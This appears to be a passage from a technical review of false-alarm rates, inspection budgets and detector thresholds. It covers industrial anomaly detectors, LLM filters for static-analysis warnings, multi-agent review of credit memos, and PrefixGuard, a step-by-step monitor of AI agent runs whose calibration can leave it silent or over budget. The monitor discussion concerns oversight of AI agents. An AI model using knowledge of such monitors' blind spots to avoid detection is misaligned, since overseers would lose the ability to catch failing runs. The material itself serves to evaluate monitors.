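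Other studies suggest that the kind of extra work matters. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts, such as those asking for explanations and proposed fixes, can make models criticise correct code more. But in *RTLReviewBench*, asking for the reasoning before the verdict was the most effective change. Asking a model to list mismatches may encourage it to search for problems, while reasoning before a verdict gives it a chance to dismiss them. This is only a possible explanation for the difference, because the studies used different tasks and models. In the Seaquest study, tripling the budget for writing a monitor didn't reduce false alarms, but that budget was for building the detector, not for probing a system.

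### A budget experiment

A direct test would give the same agent the same cases under several probe limits, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40. Half the cases would be healthy and half would be matched versions with a fault. The faulty cases would show whether the agent raises fewer false alarms only because it has become more reluctant to report anything. The healthy cases should include harmless oddities, such as old error messages and deliberate restrictions. The agent must be allowed to answer "no fault" and, as a separate option, "inconclusive".

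The experimenters would count individual checks instead of turns and assign the limits at random. They would also tell the agent its limit in every run or in none, since an agent that knows it has five probes may choose them differently.

A maximum number of probes affects only the runs that would otherwise exceed it. If an agent usually stops after eight probes, raising its limit from 20 to 40 will change very little. Some runs should therefore have a minimum instead, requiring the agent to make at least 20 or 40 probes before answering. To separate the effect of searching from that of confirming, the experimenters could let half of these agents use the extra probes freely and have the other half use them to test their leading suspicion by a different method.

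The results would distinguish between the possible effects:

| With more probes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| False alarms rise and non-answers fall by about as much | The tighter limit was cutting off runs that would have ended in false alarms |
| False alarms rise and correct "no fault" answers fall | The agent is finding more harmless oddities to report |
| False alarms fall and detections hold steady | The agent is using the extra probes to check its suspicions |
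| False alarms and detections both fall | The agent has become more reluctant to report any fault |

Telling a 10% false-alarm rate from a 20% one takes about 200 no-fault runs per probe limit, ideally each on a different healthy case. FaulT-Bench has only 72 healthy scenarios, about a third of that number. Testing four limits, with an equal number of faulty runs, would take 1,600 runs. At FaulT-Bench's average of $0.39 per run, that would cost about $620, although runs with 40 probes would cost more than average.

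## How many false alarms an inspection budget can bear

Somebody has to check every alarm, so operators need to translate a false-positive rate into working time. For a detector that makes a steady stream of decisions, the daily cost of its false alarms is:

minutes per day = decisions per day × share of cases without a fault × false-positive rate × minutes per check

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) converts false-positive rates into daily false alarms for detectors that watch industrial plants. A detector that decides every 30 seconds whether there is a fault makes 2,880 decisions a day. Nearly all of them concern a healthy plant, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three. If each alarm took 15 minutes to check, the checks would take more than seven hours a day at the higher rate and about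 43 minutes at the lower one.

Operators can also run the calculation backwards, from the time they have to the rate they can afford:

affordable false-positive rate = minutes per day / (decisions per day × share of cases without a fault × minutes per check)

An hour a day is enough for four 15-minute checks, which allows a false alarm rate of about 0.14%. If that hour has to cover 20 such monitors, each can have a rate of only 0.007%. The allowable rate is lower where faults are common, because real alarms also take time to check, and higher where one check can settle a whole burst of false alarms.

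### Fixing the false-alarm rate before measuring detection

Blakely set a false-positive budget of 0.1% before seeing any results, then compared 11 detectors by how many faults each detected within it. A more common summary, the area under the ROC curve, combines the detection rates at every possible threshold, including many that are useless in practice. A false-positive rate of 10%, for example, would mean 288 false alarms a day. Fixing the budget beforehand also stops evaluators from choosing the one that makes their preferred detector look best.

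The detection rate is the share of disturbed samples that exceed a threshold, which is set so that at most 0.1% of normal samples exceed it. One detector had about 11,500 normal samples, so at most 11 could exceed the threshold. When the budget is this tight, the threshold depends on a few extreme scores, even in a large test.

Blakely tested the detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real test loop cooled by liquid sodium. The disturbances imitated cyberattacks, such as a slow drift in a sensor or a replay of old readings. Within the 0.1% budget, the best of four classical statistical methods flagged essentially every disturbed sample for six of seven disturbances on the simulator, and for five of the same seven on the real loop. The two neural detectors' detection rates fell much more from the simulator to the real loop. When an attack made a control loop unstable,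 the better of the two flagged 90% of the disturbed samples on the simulator and 1% on the real loop. A detection rate measured in simulation may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a real plant, even at the same alarm budget.

The budget limits the false-alarm rate, but detectors with the same rate can raise different numbers of alarms because some produce scores more often than others. One of the neural detectors gave 144 scores a day, about one for every 20 from the others, so at a 0.1% rate it would raise a false alarm about once a week. Blakely also set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so their false-alarm rates on new data could be higher. The figures of three and 29 alarms a day were calculated from the target rates, not counted in a control room.

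### Monitors that fall silent or exceed their budget

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways a declared budget can fail. Their monitor reads an AI agent's run step by step, estimates the risk that the run will fail, and raises an alarm when that risk passes a threshold. They set the threshold using successful runs set aside for this purpose, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs.

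The main monitor is a neural network, but Huang and colleagues also tried finite automata, which are easier to inspect. An automaton moves between a few states as the agent works, and each state has a fixed risk score. For comparison, the researchers trained 48 automata directly on the agents' steps. With the 10% budget, 25 of the 48 raised no alarms on any test run.

This happened because the automata had too few distinct scores. On the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, the threshold was set using 136 successful runs, and the rule allowed at most 12 of them to cause an alarm. In automata that Huang and colleagues built by their preferred method, between 15 and 62 of those runs reached the highest-risk state, so letting that state raise an alarm would exceed the false-alarm budget. No other state could raise one either, because a threshold low enough to include a lower-risk state would also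 include the highest-risk one. These automata therefore raised no alarms on WebArena too, although they ranked risks almost as well as the neural network did.

A silent monitor meets any false-alarm budget but detects nothing.

Finer scores can solve the problem. On another benchmark, Huang and colleagues increased the number of states from around a dozen to between 80 and 167. The number of silent automata fell from 13 to one, and the quality of the risk ranking hardly changed. Alternatively, the monitor can raise an alarm in only a random share of the runs that reach the top state. If 23% of successful runs reach that state, raising an alarm in two fifths of them gives a false-alarm rate of about 9%, but the monitor would also catch only two fifths of the failures that reach that state.

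On τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, the neural network's false-alarm rate on new runs averaged between 10.8% and 13.1%, depending on how far ahead the network had to predict. All 18 trained versions exceeded 10%.

Chance could explain much of this. Like other thresholds based on healthy runs, this one meets its target only on average across possible calibration sets. With 718 successful runs for calibration and 718 for testing, random error from the two sets combined has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. The worst result is about two standard deviations above the target, and the mildest is only about half a standard deviation above it. The 18 versions also used the same calibration and test runs, so their results are not independent evidence of a problem.

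An operator who needs more assurance can set a stricter threshold. The rule allowed 70 of the 718 calibration runs to cause an alarm. Allowing only about 58 would give 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 10%, but the monitor would miss some additional failures. Both thresholds still depend on future runs resembling the calibration runs. Every task in the τ²-Bench test also appeared in the training and calibration data, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how the monitor performs on new tasks or agents.

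### When most alarms are false

Software companies have long dealt with large numbers of false alarms. Static analysers, which look for bugs in code without running it, often report errors that can't happen. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied this at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They interviewed developers and collected 433 alarms that an in-house analyser had raised on advertising software. Company reviewers had already judged which alarms were real.

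Of the 433 alarms, 328 (75.8%) were false, though the paper gives the rate as "over 76%". Developers spent an average of 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. At that rate, the false ones would have taken 55 to 109 hours. Some probably took longer, because when a reviewer judged an alarm false, a second reviewer checked the decision.

The 76% is one minus the precision, not a false-positive rate. Calculating a false-positive rate would also take the number of clean places in the code that the analyser examined:

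| Clean places examined | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are false | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 328 | 105 | 76% | 3.3% |
| 100,000 | 328 | 105 | 76% | 0.33% |
| 1,000,000 | 328 | 105 | 76% | 0.03% |

The study doesn't give this number, so any of these rows could describe the analyser. The share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate of real bugs. If developers fixed half of the real bugs and scanned the code again, that share would rise from 76% to 86%.

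Du and colleagues then tested language models as a filter to decide which alarms people need to see. The most effective methods combined a language model with further program analysis. LLM4PFA, one of these methods, removed 94–98% of the false alarms, depending on the language model it used. That leaves 7 to 20 of the 328 and would save roughly 50 to 105 hours of checking. Across all the methods, processing an alarm took 2 to 110 seconds and cost $0.0011 to $0.12, so the most expensive method would have processed the whole set for about $52.

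The filter, LLM4PFA, had a false-positive rate of 2–6% on 328 cases that reviewers considered clean. But another detector had already wrongly flagged all of these cases, so the rate would probably be different on ordinary code.

### What a filter throws away

A filter can also discard real bugs, and nobody looks at those again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms.

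One paper argues that confirming a bug is easier than dismissing one, because a single run that triggers the error is enough to confirm it, while dismissing it means ruling out every possible run. In one of the paper's examples, a language-model filter and human reviewers had both dismissed a warning about a real bug in a driver. The driver rejects any value above 16 before using the value to fill a list of 16 items, but after this check it shortens the value from 64 bits to 32. A certain large negative number passes the check and then turns into 17, which is too many items.

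Their system, EVIDENT, has a language model write a small program that sets up the conditions around the suspicious code. A conventional analyser then tries to prove that the error can't occur, and EVIDENT drops the warning only if the proof succeeds. EVIDENT also checks that the model's program hasn't accidentally hidden a bug, for example by limiting the input to a plausible range such as 0 to 16.

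With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 bugs. Methods that let the same model make the final decision removed more false alarms but also removed 11 to 18 bugs. Their accuracy was still 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher than EVIDENT's, because four fifths of the warnings were false.

The loss doesn't show up in precision either. Of the 98 warnings EVIDENT kept, 41% were real. The published figures imply 38–45% for the other methods, so developers working through the remaining warnings would notice little difference.

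The same figures show that, for each bug they lost, the other methods removed between one and two more false alarms than EVIDENT did. If each check takes 10 to 20 minutes, as at Tencent, losing a real bug in a device driver saves at most about 40 minutes.

EVIDENT lost none of 40 bugs, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on its loss rate is 7.2%, or 8.8% for a two-sided interval. It also lost none with three other language models, but those tests used the same 40 bugs, so the bound stays the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee that the small program preserves every way of triggering the error.

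### When a more sensitive detector is worth its false alarms

Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, gives a rule for deciding, at any base rate, whether extra detections justify extra false alarms. Let p be the base rate, H the detection rate, F the false-positive rate, w_M the cost of a missed fault and w_F the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of errors per case is:

p × (1 − H) × w_M + (1 − p) × F × w_F

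Suppose a more sensitive detector raises the detection rate by ΔH and the false-positive rate by ΔF. Per case, it saves p × ΔH × w_M in missed faults and adds (1 − p) × ΔF × w_F in false alarms. It is worth using when the saving is larger, that is, when:

w_M / w_F > (ΔF / ΔH) × (1 − p) / p

Evaluators can measure ΔF / ΔH in a test, but (1 − p) / p depends on how common faults are where the detector will be used. This second ratio is 1.7 when 37% of cases have a fault, as in Liu's test, and 49 when 2% do.

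Liu applied the rule to language models that review credit memos, short documents that assess whether to lend to a customer. A program generated 300 memos and planted errors in them, such as two different figures for the same income. Each memo had to meet six requirements, giving 1,800 cases, of which 1,136 were clean. A single agent checked all six requirements in one call, while a team of three agents, each running on the same model, checked two requirements each. Liu also ran the single agent three times and combined the results in two ways, flagging a case if a majority of runs flagged it or if any run did. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

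| Model | Single agent | Team | Majority of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3%, 16.0% | 73.3%, 25.4% | 58.9%, 14.0% | 85.4%, 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2%, 4.7% | 83.4%, 7.6% | 84.0%, 4.8% | 95.6%, 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5%, 1.3% | 87.7%, 2.5% | 84.3%, 0.3% | 92.9%, 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4%, 0.0% | 99.1%, 1.3% | 99.7%, 0.0% | 100%, 0.1% |

The team raised more false alarms than the single agent with every model, and it caught more errors with every model except Sonnet, whose single agent already caught almost all of them. With Qwen3.5 27B, the detection rate rose by 4.2 points and the false-positive rate by 2.9, so ΔF / ΔH is 0.69. At a base rate of 2%, there are 49 error-free cases for every error, so the team is worth using if missing an error is more than 0.69 × 49 = 34 times as bad as a false alarm. At the test's own base rate of 37%,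 that threshold would be 1.2.

Sampling error makes the figure of 34 very uncertain. The 95% interval for ΔF / ΔH runs from 0.21 to 2.73, which puts the break-even point anywhere from 10 to 134. A bank that considers a missed error 50 times as costly as a false alarm couldn't tell from this test whether to use the team.

The interval also leaves out two other sources of uncertainty:

- Some of the team's false alarms pointed to real errors. An agent would quote a sentence that was wrong but report it under a requirement that the memo met. An inspector who followed up such an alarm would still find the error. Without these alarms, ΔF for Qwen3.5 27B falls from 2.9 to 1.1 points and the break-even point from 34 to about 13.
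- The instructions matter. In the main test, Liu told the agents to decide each requirement once and not return to it. On 100 memos without this instruction, the Qwen3.5 27B team caught only 0.4 points more errors than the single agent and had 12.3 points more false alarms. The break-even point would then be well over 1,000, and the gain in detection is too small to distinguish from zero.

Some of the team's false alarms arose because agents couldn't see the requirements assigned to other agents. The Sonnet agent checking the income figures flagged a sentence that correctly added a housing allowance, because the requirement covering such sums was assigned to another agent. When Liu showed each agent the full list of requirements, Sonnet's false alarms fell from 15 to 3.

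### Majority votes

Running one agent three times was usually a better use of the extra calls than dividing the work among a team. At a base rate of 2%, Liu found that a majority vote of the three runs had the lowest expected loss as long as a missed error was less than roughly 15 to 55 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the model. Above that, flagging a case if any of the three runs flagged it did best. The team did not do best at any ratio Liu tried.

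The case for voting is clearest with Haiku, whose majority vote had a higher detection rate and a lower false-positive rate than a single run. Voting is therefore worth using with Haiku at any base rate, if the errors it prevents justify three times the tokens. The comparison is harder to interpret for the two Qwen models, because Liu ran the single agent at a temperature of 0 and the three voting runs at 0.7. With Qwen3.5 27B, each of the three runs alone flagged between 7.0% and 8.5% of clean cases. The vote flagged 4.8%, which was lower than any of those runs but not lower than the single agent at temperature 0.

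Voting also can't remove mistakes that recur. If the three Qwen3.5 27B runs had made independent mistakes, a majority vote would have flagged about 1.7% of clean cases, but it flagged 4.8%. The smaller Qwen model flagged one requirement in more than half of the memos that met it, because it repeatedly treated a correctly rounded number as an error.

### When there are more alarms than people can check

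Liu's rule assumes that each extra false alarm adds the same cost. This fails once inspectors run out of time, because every false alarm they check then takes the place of another alarm that might be real. If they check alarms in random order and can't finish, the number of faults they find is:

faults found = number of alarms checked × precision

The table applies this to the Qwen3.5 27B results, for 1,000 cases with a base rate of 2%, or 20 errors. The rates are assumed to carry over from Liu's memos.

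| Arrangement | Alarms | Real alarms | Errors found with 60 checks | Errors found with 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.8 |
| Team | 91 | 16.7 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| Majority of three | 64 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 16.8 |
| Any of three | 190 | 19.1 | 6.0 | 19.1 |

The most sensitive arrangement finds the most errors when there is time for 200 checks, but the fewest when there is time for only 60. With the smaller budget, the team does worse than the single agent it was meant to improve on. Which detector is best therefore depends on the inspection budget.

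Ranking the alarms avoids much of this loss. If a detector gives each case a score, inspectors can start with the most suspicious ones. If an agent answers only yes or no, running it several times gives a rough ranking by how often it flags each case. If inspectors first checked the cases that at least two of the three runs had flagged, 60 checks would find about 16 errors instead of 6.
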